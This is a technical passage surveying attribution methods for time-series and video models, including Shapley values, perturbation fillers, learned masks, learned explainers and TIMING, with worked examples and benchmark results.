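The units that a test like KARMA's removes determine what it can distinguish. The same is true of Shapley values, where the units are called players. In a time series, a player can be a whole variable, an event, a window of time or a single cell, and in a video it is usually a frame. Each player gets one score, so the choice of players determines what the scores can show about time.

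### Choosing the players

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains models that forecast temperature from the last 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables. An exact calculation covers every subset of the players, so each extra player doubles the work.

| Players | Number of players | Subsets | What the scores can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour windows | 4 | 16 | a part of the day |
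| Whole variables | 14 | 16,384 | a variable |
| Hours | 24 | 16.8 million | an hour |
| One variable in one six-hour window | 56 | $7 \times 10^{16}$ | a variable in a part of the day |
| Single cells | 336 | $10^{101}$ | a reading |

With $T$ time steps and $D$ variables there are $2^{TD}$ subsets of cells, so methods that score single cells have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. Grouping cells into larger players makes the calculation manageable but loses detail, because the score of a six-hour window can't show which hour or variable was responsible. In *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), Kim and Park compromise by making each player a group of related variables over one stretch of time.

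The scores of small players, such as single readings, do not generally add up to the score of a larger player that contains them, such as a whole variable. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three readings are all present (variable A at steps 1 and 2, and variable B at step 1) and 0 otherwise. With readings as players, each gets 1/3, so A's total is 2/3. With variables as players, A and B get 1/2 each, because the output is 0 if either is missing. Both answers are correct for their own players, so saying that A contributed two thirds means little unless the reader knows what the players were.

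Researchers often cut long series into segments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight segmentation methods on five data sets and four classifiers. The number of segments affected explanation quality more than the segmentation method did, and equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than those from algorithms that detect changes in the series.

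Users often want scores for single time steps as well, and these can be derived from segment scores either by copying a segment's score to each of its steps or by dividing it equally among them. If a 50-step segment scores 0.5 and a 5-step segment scores 0.4, copying ranks the steps in the long segment first. Dividing gives those steps 0.01 each and the steps in the short segment 0.08 each, which reverses the ranking. Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing improved the results of deletion-style tests in the vast majority of cases. Equal division is still an assumption, since a single spike may account for the whole segment's score.

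In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) argue that the choice of players matters more than the choice of replacements for missing values. They trained classifiers on artificial recordings for which they could calculate the correct Shapley values exactly or almost exactly. They defined a method's error as one minus the correlation between its scores and the correct ones. On recordings of joints moving rhythmically, as in walking, a method that generates missing values with a neural network had an error of 0.87 when the players were time windows and 0.22 when they were joints.

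Papillon and colleagues explain that all windows of a regular movement contain the same information. The class also depended only on one joint's average position over the whole recording, so no moment mattered more than the others. But a simpler method, which filled gaps with values from other recordings, had an error of 0.16 with either kind of player. Using windows as players caused large errors mainly for methods that predicted the missing values from the remaining ones, so this example doesn't show that the choice of players matters more than how the gaps are filled.

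### Events, and the pruning of old ones

In *TimeSHAP* (2020), Bento, Saleiro and colleagues explain a recurrent network that flags bank accounts that a criminal may have taken over. Its input is the account's history of events, such as logins and transactions, with several variables for each event. TimeSHAP produces one set of scores for events, another for variables over the whole history and a third for cells, each of which is one variable at one event. It estimates all three with KernelSHAP.

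The median history had 138.5 events, so exact scores for events alone would involve more than $10^{41}$ subsets. TimeSHAP reduces the number by merging old events into a single player. It splits the history into an old block and a recent block and runs the network on four versions of the input, with both blocks, either one or neither. The score of the old block is then

$$\phi_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{old})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{recent})\big]$$

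TimeSHAP looks for the largest block of older events whose score is below a chosen tolerance and does not divide credit among the events in it. A tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median number of events that needed their own scores from 138.5 to 14. In the histories that the network flagged, earlier events still accounted for 59% of the score on average, and the latest event for 41%.

Pruning can hide an old event that matters only together with a recent one. Suppose a new password 60 events ago and a large transfer today add 0.04 to the fraud score together, and neither has any effect alone. The formula gives the old block half of that, 0.02, which is below the tolerance, so TimeSHAP prunes it. The transfer gets the other 0.02, so it looks mildly suspicious on its own. If the joint effect were 0.4, the old block would get 0.2 and escape pruning, but the user would still see two separate scores,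 with no sign that each event's effect depended on the other event.

The effects of old events can also cancel out. If one event raises the fraud score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, a block that contains both gets zero credit, and TimeSHAP may prune two of the most influential events in the history. A user could check for this by repeating the analysis with a much lower tolerance and seeing whether any old events reappear.

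When Papillon and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on three artificial data sets without a regular rhythm, its errors ranged from 0.35 to 0.37. Ordinary KernelSHAP with windows as players had errors from 0.28 to 0.41, so TimeSHAP was no clear improvement. The test may understate TimeSHAP's accuracy, because they combined its scores for single steps into window totals, which generally differ from the scores the windows would get as players. They also did not test it on recurrent networks, which Bento and colleagues designed it for.

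### Frames as players

The Element Shapley Values that picked out the open cupboard and the closed door treat each frame as a player. Price and Damen leave out an absent frame and give the network a shorter clip, whereas other methods blank out the frame. If frame 3 of a four-frame clip is absent, the network receives frames 1, 2 and 4 in that order. This avoids artificial footage but requires a network that accepts clips of different lengths.

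One of the two networks they explain, TSN, merges the scores of separate frames, so it can take any number of them. The other, TRN, relates the frames to one another and needs a fixed number. For TRN, Price and Damen trained eight small classifiers on the same frame features, one for each length from one to eight frames, and averaged their outputs. For a clip $X$ of $n$ frames, with $n$ no larger than 8, the combined model is

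$$f(X)=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\bar f_s(X)$$

where $\bar f_s(X)$ is the average output of the $s$-frame classifier over all the ordered subsequences of that length. In an eight-frame clip, one eighth of the output therefore comes from single frames, where order plays no part.

Exact scores for a 49-frame video would need about $10^{14}$ evaluations. Price and Damen start with all the single frames, extend them one frame at a time and keep a random sample of the resulting subsequences at each length. Each evaluation helps to score every frame, because it serves as a "with" case for the frames in the subsequence and a "without" case for the others. The 49-frame video then needed only about 49,000 evaluations. On 16-frame clips, for which they could also calculate exact scores, the scores estimated from less than 19% of the subsequences had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact ones.

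Price and Damen applied the method to Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips with 174 action classes. They call a frame supporting if its score for a class is positive and distracting otherwise. On average, half the frames in an eight-frame clip lowered TRN's score for the correct class. Removing the four lowest-scored frames raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% when Grad-CAM ranked the frames and 7% when integrated gradients did.

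These gains aren't available in practice, because the ranking uses the correct class, which is what the classifier has to predict. The comparison between methods is fairer, since all three rankings used the correct class. It still somewhat favours Element Shapley Values, because the test leaves out frames in the same way that method does to calculate its scores.

The scores also varied with position in ways that make sense for the action. For clips of someone plugging one thing into another, the late frames scored highest. The data set has a separate class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again, and only the end of the clip distinguishes the two.

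The three methods agreed more closely for TSN than for TRN. Element Shapley Values had a correlation with integrated gradients of 0.85 for TSN and 0.60 for TRN, and a correlation with Grad-CAM of 0.89 for TSN and 0.56 for TRN. The choice of method therefore mattered more for TRN, which relates frames to one another and so gives users more reason to ask about timing.

Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, objects that scores from an added multi-length model do not explain the original network. The objection is fair when the goal is to explain an existing fixed-length network. It does not apply to TSN, which needs no added model, or to Price and Damen's combined classifiers for TRN, which made the predictions as well as the explanations. Wijayasingha avoids the problem by keeping the clip at its full length and replacing each missing frame with a copy of a neighbouring one.

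Near-duplicate frames cause a different difficulty because they share credit. If ten frames show the same open cupboard, each may score less than a single frame of the door closing. Wijayasingha therefore treats groups of frames as the players. Starting at the beginning of the clip, the algorithm adds frames to a group until replacing the whole group with one repeated frame would change the model's lead for its top class by more than a threshold. It then starts a new group. The algorithm tests each group with the rest of the video intact, so replacing all the groups at once may change the output more than replacing any one of them did. Wijayasingha acknowledges this and recommends a lower threshold, which gives smaller groups, when the video with all groups replaced has to stay close to the original.

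Credit sharing also complicates claims about video-language models. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used frames and words as players in six such models, with between 10 and 180 frames per video. Single frames scored much lower than single words, especially in models that take many frames, and Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video. But removing one of 180 similar frames should change little even if the model depends entirely on the video. The total for all frames is a better guide, and it still showed video contributing less than its share in all but VideoLLaMA3, the model with 180 frames. Random estimation errors in many small scores may inflate VideoLLaMA3's frame total, because Pollard and Wray add the scores' absolute values.

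### Readings and forecast steps

TempShap scores every reading separately for every step of the forecast. The quantity it divides is a gain in accuracy. If $y_h$ is the true value at forecast step $h$, and $\hat y_h(S)$ is the forecast when only the readings in $S$ are present and the others have their training averages, the value of $S$ is

$$v_h(S)=-\big(y_h-\hat y_h(S)\big)^2$$

For example, suppose a model has two readings and the true temperature turns out to be 10 degrees. The model forecasts 6 with neither reading, 8 with only the first, 7 with only the second and 9 with both. The squared errors are 16, 4, 9 and 1, so the readings together reduce the error by 15. If the first reading is added before the second, it accounts for 12 of this and the second for 3. In the opposite order, the second accounts for 7 and the first for 8. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders,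 10 for the first reading and 5 for the second.

If the true temperature had been 5 degrees, the same forecasts would have had squared errors of 1, 9, 4 and 16, and the Shapley values would have been −10 and −5. The scores change sign, even though the readings are the same, because the readings now move the forecast away from the truth. TempShap explains past errors, so it needs the true outcomes. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that divides the forecast itself, which would work before the outcome is known. On nine combinations of data set and model, using this version shifted the average position of the credit by at most 0.3 time steps, though in one case a different variable ranked first.

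To estimate the scores, TempShap restores the readings one at a time in a random order, then again in the reverse order, as in the example. For the weather data, each order takes 337 model runs, one with every reading absent and one after restoring each of the 336 readings. TempShap uses the same runs to score every reading at every forecast step, because each run produces the whole forecast. With 32 pairs of orders, the setting Zhao and colleagues used for most of their results, explaining one window takes 21,568 runs.

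If a forecaster is a weighted sum of its inputs, a single pair of opposite orders gives the exact values. Pairing also helps with many other models. For an LSTM on the weather data, one pair gave a relative error of 22%, compared with 60% for two unrelated orders.

The result is one score for each window $n$, forecast step $h$, input time $t$ and variable $i$. Zhao and colleagues summarise the scores in two profiles for each variable:

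$$g_i(t)=\operatorname*{mean}_{n,h}\big|\phi_{n,h}(t,i)\big|,\qquad D_i(h)=\operatorname*{mean}_{n,t}\big|\phi_{n,h}(t,i)\big|$$

The first profile shows which parts of the input window mattered, and the second shows how much the variable mattered at each forecast step. As with WinTSR, a reading's score can differ from one forecast step to the next, but the two profiles alone can lose these differences. For example, suppose a variable's latest reading affects only the next hour and its oldest reading affects only the last hour of the forecast. Both profiles could stay the same if the two readings swapped effects. The profiles also leave out signs, so a variable that helps half the forecasts and harms the other half looks important.

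Zhao and colleagues tested the profiles on artificial data with known answers. In one test, two variables affected the target only through short stretches of a 24-step window, centred on positions 9.5 and 17.5. TempShap estimated the centres at 9.7 and 17.0. In a second test, a variable's influence shrank by 15% with each forecast step, and the forecast profile followed that decline. In a third, the influence of four variables declined together while their ranking stayed the same, and TempShap recovered both patterns.

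On a similar task with true centres at 9 and 17, TempShap gave 9.4 and 16.4. PAX-TS, which changes small parts of the series without computing Shapley values, gave 9.4 and 15.2. *GroupSegment-SHAP* gave 13.0 and 11.5, which puts the two stretches in the wrong order, because its groups mixed the relevant variables with others. Methods that scored only whole variables or whole time windows could not show when each variable mattered.

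The results on real data were less clear, and most of the profiles over the input window were nearly flat across the nine combinations. The average position of the credit ranged from 11.4 to 14.3, compared with 11.5 for a completely flat profile. Differences between models were clearer across the forecast steps. On the weather data, the ranking of variables by accumulated credit settled at step 2 for a linear forecaster, but not until step 16 for the LSTM and step 17 for the transformer.

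Shapley values have the clearest advantage over removing one reading at a time when inputs are redundant. Zhao and colleagues built data with two noisy copies of the same signal and measured how much the error rose when both were removed. With a correlation of 0.98 between the copies, one-at-a-time removal credited the pair with only 50% of that rise, because each copy made up for the loss of the other. TempShap, the Shapley method, credited the pair with 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the methods was within the random variation.

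That 104% depends on using cells as players. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole variables as players and calculated the Shapley values exactly, the pair got 347% of its joint value on average, and the figure varied widely between runs. Removing a variable's whole history may have produced very unfamiliar inputs, but such a result is also possible under the rules for Shapley values, which fix the total over all players but not the share of any particular pair.

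The practical benefit is also uncertain. TempShap's rankings did better than those from one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 deletion tests that replaced readings with their averages. When the tests used values predicted from the remaining readings, TempShap did better in only 11.

Scores for cells, frames and events all show when something counted and how much, though they differ in how precisely they locate it. In one bank history that Bento and colleagues explain, an enrolment, a login and a transaction follow one another, a pattern that fits an account takeover. TimeSHAP can give all three events high scores, but a fraud analyst would still have to reorder them to find out whether the network detects the pattern or only the individual events.

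## Removing observations without breaking the series

Occlusion, integrated gradients, WinTSR and most of the Shapley methods above need a filler value for a missing reading. The filler can change a model's output by itself. Suppose a monitoring model outputs the average heart rate plus the largest change between neighbouring readings. For the readings 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98, the average is 94 and the largest change is 2, so the output is 96. The table shows the occlusion score of the third reading with four different fillers, where 80 is the average heart rate in the training data.

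| Filler | Resulting series | Score from the average | Score from the largest change | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90, 92, 0, 96, 98 | 18.8 | −94 | −75.2 |
| Training average | 90, 92, 80, 96, 98 | 2.8 | −14 | −11.2 |
| Previous reading | 90, 92, 92, 96, 98 | 0.4 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Average of the neighbours | 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the jump the filler creates counts five times as much as the lost reading and makes the score negative. A trained network's reaction to such an out-of-distribution input is even harder to predict.

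The last row has the opposite problem: the score is zero even though the model uses the missing reading to calculate its average. This happens because the filler, the average of the neighbours, equals that reading. A realistic filler can restore the information the method was meant to remove. Researchers have tried to avoid artificial jumps by sampling fillers from a model of the data, by learning masks and fillers, and by altering only part of the series at a time.

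### Sampled replacements

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed Feature Importance in Time (FIT) for models that update their prediction at every time step, such as a patient's risk of death. For a set of variables $S$ at time $t$, the score is

$$I(S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

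KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The first term is the shift in the prediction since the previous step. The second term is the part of that shift that remains unexplained when the model is given only the chosen variables from the current step.

Suppose the predicted risk rises from 20% to 60% at hour 10. The first term is then 0.38. If the new blood pressure reading alone would have raised the risk to 50%, the unexplained part is 0.02 and blood pressure scores 0.36. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to only 25%, heart rate scores 0.11. A variable that alone would have lowered the risk to 10% scores −0.37.

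The first term is the same for every variable at a given hour, and no score can exceed it. If the blood pressure then stays dangerously low and the risk stays at 60%, the first term is zero and no later reading can get a positive score. FIT therefore explains changes in a prediction but reveals little about evidence that keeps it unchanged.

To calculate the second term, FIT fills in the variables outside $S$. It trains a recurrent network, the generator, on the same kind of series as the model. From the readings up to the previous step, the generator predicts a joint normal distribution for all the variables at the current step, including the correlations between them. FIT fixes the variables in $S$ at their real values, draws the others from the distribution conditional on those values, runs the model on each draw and averages the outputs. If blood pressure usually falls when heart rate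 rises, a high heart rate leads to low draws for blood pressure.

These fillers are more plausible than zeros, but using them makes FIT a true-to-the-data attribution method, which can assign importance to readings that the model doesn't use. Their plausibility also depends on the generator. A normal distribution has a single peak, so for a setting that is always either 0 or 100, many draws would fall in between.

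Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial data with known answers. In the simplest dataset, the label changed from 0 to 1 at the first spike in any of three variables. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was 0.87. An occlusion method that draws replacement values from the variable's recorded values scored slightly higher, at 0.93. In two harder datasets, a hidden state switched back and forth and determined which variable affected the outcome. FIT scored 0.17 and 0.16 on these, and no other method scored above 0.05.

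The answer key in the harder sets suited FIT because it marked a variable as important only at the moment the state changed, which captures the cause of the change. Later studies marked the relevant variable at every time step, which captures everything the outcome depends on. With that later key, *TIMING* reports an average precision of 0.52 for FIT and 0.92 for integrated gradients on the second of these sets.

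In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on intensive-care records by removing the 50 highest-scored readings of patients whose risk of death had changed sharply, replacing each with the previous reading. The area under the model's ROC curve fell by 0.133 with FIT's scores and by 0.095 with those of the next-best method. FIT's advantage did not hold for a second model, which predicted treatments such as ventilation. There the drop was 0.050 with FIT's scores and 0.072 with those of a gradient-based Shapley method.

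### Delayed effects

FIT credits a reading only for the prediction at its own time step, so a spike at hour 5 that triggers an alarm at hour 7 gets no credit for the alarm. Leung, Rooke and colleagues designed Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT) to find such delayed effects (*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, 2021).

Removing the reading at hour 5 alone may have little effect, since later readings of the same variable often carry the same information. WinIT therefore removes whole stretches and compares them. Let $i(a,b)$ be the change in the prediction at step $b$ when WinIT replaces all of a variable's readings from step $a$ to step $b$. The score of the reading at step $a$ for a later prediction is

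$$I(a,b)=i(a,b)-i(a+1,b)$$

For the prediction at hour 7, replacing hours 5 to 7 removes the spike, while replacing only hours 6 and 7 leaves it in place. These replacements have very different effects on the prediction, so hour 5 gets a high score. Hour 4 gets almost no score, because replacing hours 4 to 7 and replacing hours 5 to 7 both remove the spike. WinIT then averages a reading's scores over the predictions in a window of $N$ steps, starting at the reading's own step. The user has to choose $N$, and effects that appear after this window get no score.

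Leung and colleagues repeated the spike test with a delay between the spike and the label change. They explained a GRU's predictions and set WinIT's window to ten steps.

| Method | AUPR, immediate effect | AUPR, delayed effect |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Dynamask | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| FIT | 0.80 | 0.002 |

WinIT clearly solved the problem it was built for, which was detecting delayed effects. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, also did well, and integrated gradients did as well with the delay as without it. Both methods explain a later prediction in terms of all the earlier readings, so they have no special difficulty with delays. FIT failed because its definition of importance excludes delayed effects.

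Subtracting one stretch's score from another's can also produce odd results. Suppose a model outputs reading 5 minus reading 6, both readings are 2, and the generator always replaces a reading with 0. Replacing both readings leaves the output at 0, and replacing only reading 6 changes it by 2. Reading 5 then scores 0 − 2 = −2 and reading 6 scores 2, although the model gives them equal weight.

WinIT's generator predicts the missing stretch from earlier readings, without using the other variables' values during that stretch. A generated fall in blood pressure may therefore clash with a recorded heart rate that stayed normal. Because the generator is forecasting, its errors are also likely to grow with the length of the stretch.

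*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* reports a test on a two-step model that forecasts from today's value and yesterday's. FIT and WinIT both gave yesterday's value a score of zero, although it affects the forecast. FIT's zero may follow from its restriction to the same time step, but WinIT's formula gives a different result. With normally distributed readings and the weights and variances from the earlier comparison of Shapley values, replacing both readings changes the forecast by 1.13 on average, and replacing only today's changes it by 0.80. WinIT should therefore give yesterday's value the difference, 0.33.

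For the model that uses only today's value, the same calculation gives 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09. An accurate WinIT would therefore give yesterday's value a small score, even though it affects the output only through today's value. The reported score is zero here too, which suggests a fault in the generator or the program, so the test is weak evidence about the method itself.

### Learned masks

A mask can identify a set of cells that jointly affect a model's output without scoring each cell separately. *Series Saliency* (Pan, Hu and Zhu, 2020) looks for the smallest set of cells whose replacement makes a forecast as bad as possible. This kind of search can favour replacements that create artificial jumps over those that remove useful information, because a strange input may be the quickest way to spoil a forecast.

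Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, reversed the aim. Their method, Dynamask, looks for a small set of cells that preserves the prediction when it replaces the others. Its mask, with an entry $m_{t,i}$ for each cell, blends the real readings with a baseline, and the baseline is a moving average of the variable:

$$x'_{t,i}=\frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{t'=t-W}^{t+W}x_{t',i}$$

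Dynamask runs the model on the blended series, measures the change in the prediction and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to reduce that change. For a forecaster, the measure is the squared difference between the two forecasts. For a classifier, it is the cross-entropy, which grows as the new class probabilities move away from the original ones.

A mask of ones would preserve the prediction perfectly and explain nothing, so Dynamask adds a penalty on size. The user chooses the fraction $a$ of cells to highlight. Dynamask sorts the mask entries from lowest to highest and compares them with a list $r_a$ that has zeros for the first $1-a$ of the cells and ones for the rest:

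$$\mathcal L_a=\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M)-r_a\rVert^2$$

With four cells and $a=0.5$, the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. A mask with two ones and two zeros has no penalty, wherever the ones are. So the penalty fixes the size of the highlighted area and pushes every entry towards 0 or 1, which makes the map easier to read.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also discourage masks that change quickly over time. The version in *Series Saliency* shows how such a penalty works:

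$$\sum_{t,i}(m_{t,i}-m_{t+1,i})^2$$

One isolated cell in the middle of the series adds 2 to this sum, one for the step up and one for the step down. A block of ten neighbouring cells also adds 2, but ten separate cells add 20. The penalty therefore favours long blocks even if the model responds to isolated readings. A user has to repeat the search with a weaker penalty to tell whether a smooth block in the map comes from the model or the penalty.

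The moving average is also much better at removing sharp local changes, such as spikes, than slow ones. With $W=1$, its value at the third heart rate in the opening example is 94, the same as the reading. On any steady climb, the filler matches the readings except for small errors at the ends. If a model depended entirely on the trend, Dynamask could therefore replace nearly every cell without changing the prediction. The size penalty would still force Dynamask to highlight a fraction $a$ of the cells, with almost nothing to determine which ones.

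In Leung and colleagues' spike test, Dynamask always gave the correct cell the top rank, but its AUPR was only 0.50, probably because its nearly binary mask gave many other cells the same top score. On the data set with switching states, its AUPR of 0.28 was the highest of the methods tested, just ahead of WinIT's 0.26.

### Learned fillers

In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) objected that earlier masks used fixed fillers borrowed from work on static data, and that there was little reason to expect these to suit time series. His method, usually called ExtrMask, learns the fillers together with the mask, so it can use something other than a local average where averaging would leave the evidence in place.

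If a method chooses both the mask and the fillers to preserve a prediction, the fillers may supply the evidence for it. Suppose a classifier detects fever from a temperature above 38 degrees. A learned filler of 39 degrees would preserve the prediction even if the mask removed every real fever reading. Such methods need a constraint that keeps the fillers uninformative, and the explanation depends on how well that constraint works.

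Learned fillers tend to drift away from the training data. ContraLSP, from 2024, addressed this by training them with contrastive learning, which rewards a network for producing values close to some examples and far from others. It also uses sparse gates, which switch off most mask entries.

ExtrMask and ContraLSP were both good at finding planted cells in the artificial data with switching variables. *TIMING* reports an average precision of 0.98 and an average recall of 0.75 for ExtrMask, and 0.97 and 0.85 for ContraLSP. Integrated gradients had a similar precision, 0.92, but a recall of only 0.43. On the other dataset with hidden states, however, ExtrMask's precision fell to 0.56 and its recall to 0.01.

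On intensive-care records, removing the highest-scored fifth of the readings at once also changed the most predictions when the two methods did the scoring. But ContraLSP did worst of the 14 methods in *TIMING*'s own test, which removes readings one at a time and adds up the changes in the prediction. *TIMING* also observes that learned masks tend to give a score of zero to readings that count against the predicted class. A doctor might well want to see those readings, since they show how close the model came to a different answer.

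### Learned explainers

Dynamask searches for a new mask for every series, which is slow. A learned explainer avoids this search by training one network on many series to produce a mask for any series it receives. TimeX, first published in 2023, also tries to avoid feeding unfamiliar masked series to the original model, so it trains a second model on them to imitate the original.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, criticise the second model as a source of label leakage, in which the mask itself reveals the class. For example, an explainer could highlight the start of every healthy heartbeat and the end of every abnormal one, and the second model could learn to infer the class from the position of the highlighted cells. The mask would then look informative without marking anything that the original classifier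 uses.

Their own method, TimeX++, goes back to the original classifier and tries to give it realistic inputs. The 2026 version, which extends a method from 2024, trains two networks together:

1. The extractor, a transformer, estimates a probability $\pi_{t,i}$ of keeping each cell and draws a mask of zeros and ones.
2. TimeX++ keeps the cells marked 1 and fills the rest with random values from the data set. The result serves as a reference series.
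3. The generator receives the original series and the mask, and produces a complete new series.
4. The original classifier processes the new series, and training rewards the two networks if the prediction stays the same.

Further penalties keep the new series close to the reference and its distribution close to that of realistic data. The penalty on the mask has one part for jumps in time and another that compares each probability with a preset value $r$:

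$$\sum_{t,i}\left[\pi_{t,i}\log\frac{\pi_{t,i}}{r}+(1-\pi_{t,i})\log\frac{1-\pi_{t,i}}{1-r}\right]$$

With Zheng and colleagues' default of $r=0.5$, this part is smallest when every cell has a 50% chance of being kept. It therefore discourages empty masks as strongly as masks that keep everything, although they describe it as a way to get small, definite masks.

The comparison used a transformer classifier on four artificial data sets with known answers and on heart recordings. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

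| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| TimeX | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| WinIT | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dynamask | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

TimeX++ did best on all five, and WinIT and Dynamask did worse than plain integrated gradients. The lead over integrated gradients depends on the classifier, though. When Zheng and colleagues explained a convolutional network on FreqShapes, integrated gradients scored 0.99 and TimeX++ 0.91. On a large boiler-fault dataset, integrated gradients took about 136 times as long as a trained TimeX++, and Dynamask took more than 4,000 times as long.

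Zheng and colleagues also measured how far each kind of filler moved the series from the real data. The table gives the KL divergence between the two distributions, so lower is better.

| Filler | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Averages | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random values from the data | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
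| TimeX++ generator | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Random values from the data were no safer than zeros by this measure, and on three of the four sets they were worse or much worse. Each value is realistic by itself, but neighbouring values don't fit together. The generator made a large difference on the two SeqComb sets and very little on LowVar. Another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, gave a different order on SeqComb-UV, with random values at 0.009 and the generator at 0.078, so whether an input counts as out-of-distribution depends partly on the measure used.

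More realistic inputs were also not the main reason the maps improved. When Zheng and colleagues dropped the penalty that matches the distributions, the AUPR fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on FreqShapes, from 0.76 to 0.75 on SeqComb-MV and from 0.66 to 0.64 on the heart recordings. Dropping another term, apparently the one that ties the new series to the reference, reduced the scores to 0.19, 0.07 and 0.15. This is consistent with the risk that a learned filler, if free to generate any series, can get the required prediction from the classifier whichever observations the mask selects. The mask then no longer shows which observations matter.

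On the heart recordings, TimeX++ scored 0.62 for agreement with the expected part of the heartbeat even without the requirement that the classifier's prediction stay the same, compared with 0.66 for the full method. Removing that requirement sharply lowered the scores on the two artificial sets in this experiment. Most of the agreement on the heart recordings can therefore come from regularities in the recordings, without any information about what the classifier does. Even a map that highlights the region a cardiologist would expect may describe heartbeats in general rather than how the classifier works.

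The 2026 version can also change a prediction instead of preserving it. In this mode, the generator may alter only the cells inside the mask and is trained to reach a chosen class. On the heart recordings, it reached that class in 85% of cases and altered 8% of the cells. CoMTE, an older method that copies segments from other series, succeeded every time but altered all the cells. The generator's changes averaged about 3 units per altered cell, compared with 0.3 for CoMTE. Such large edits in so few places could well be artificial jumps, but Zheng and colleagues measured the distance from real data only for the attribution mode.

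### Partial paths

Integrated gradients need neither a generator nor a learned mask, but they evaluate the model along a path of altered inputs. With a baseline of zero, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i}(x)=x_{t,i}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\,d\alpha$$

Every input on the path is the original series multiplied by a single number $\alpha$. Halfway along, the heart rates 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98 become 45, 46, 47, 48 and 49, and each reading keeps the same ratio to its neighbours. *TIMING* points out that the path therefore never shows how the model reacts when one part of the series loses its relation to another, and that a series scaled down as a whole may be unlike anything in the training data.

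The method of the same name changes the baseline. Let the mask $M$ be 1 for cells that fade and 0 for cells that keep their real values, and let the baseline be $x'=(1-M)\odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching cells. The difference $x-x'$ is then $M\odot x$, and substituting both into the general formula for integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,i}(x,M)=x_{t,i}M_{t,i}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\alpha (M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\,d\alpha$$

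TIMING averages this quantity over many random masks, counting only those in which the cell fades. Each mask leaves $n$ randomly chosen segments unchanged, where a segment is a stretch of one variable with a length between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$. A simpler version, RandIG, randomly chooses whether to keep each cell separately, which breaks up the local pattern.

Calculating integrated gradients in full for each mask would take too long. TIMING only uses an average, so it can draw a new mask at every point on the path instead. For each cell, it adds up the gradients at the points where that cell fades, divides by the number of those points and multiplies by the reading. Explaining one intensive-care record takes about 0.04 seconds. The published pseudocode counts a cell twice if two kept segments overlap, which would distort the divisor in any reimplementation that follows it.

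The random masks can reveal some interactions that ordinary integrated gradients miss. In the earlier example of $f=x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1, integrated gradients gave each input 0.5, the same score as in an averaging model. With masking, $x_1$ scores 1 if it fades while $x_2$ keeps its value, and 0.5 if both fade. With equal numbers of both kinds of mask, each input scores 0.75, while each input of the averaging model still scores 0.5. A user could not tell from the scores alone which explanation applies, and TIMING, like integrated gradients, can't show whether the model depends on order.

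TIMING's scores for the multiplying model add up to 1.5, although the model's output is 1, so TIMING loses the completeness of integrated gradients. It keeps implementation invariance because it uses only the model's gradients, so two models with the same output for every input get the same scores.

TIMING also preserves sensitivity, meaning that if the input differs from the baseline in a single cell and the output differs too, that cell gets a nonzero score. This holds because whenever the one differing cell fades, the masked baseline equals the ordinary baseline, so TIMING gives the same score as integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, though, the guarantee covers only series with one nonzero reading, which are very unusual.

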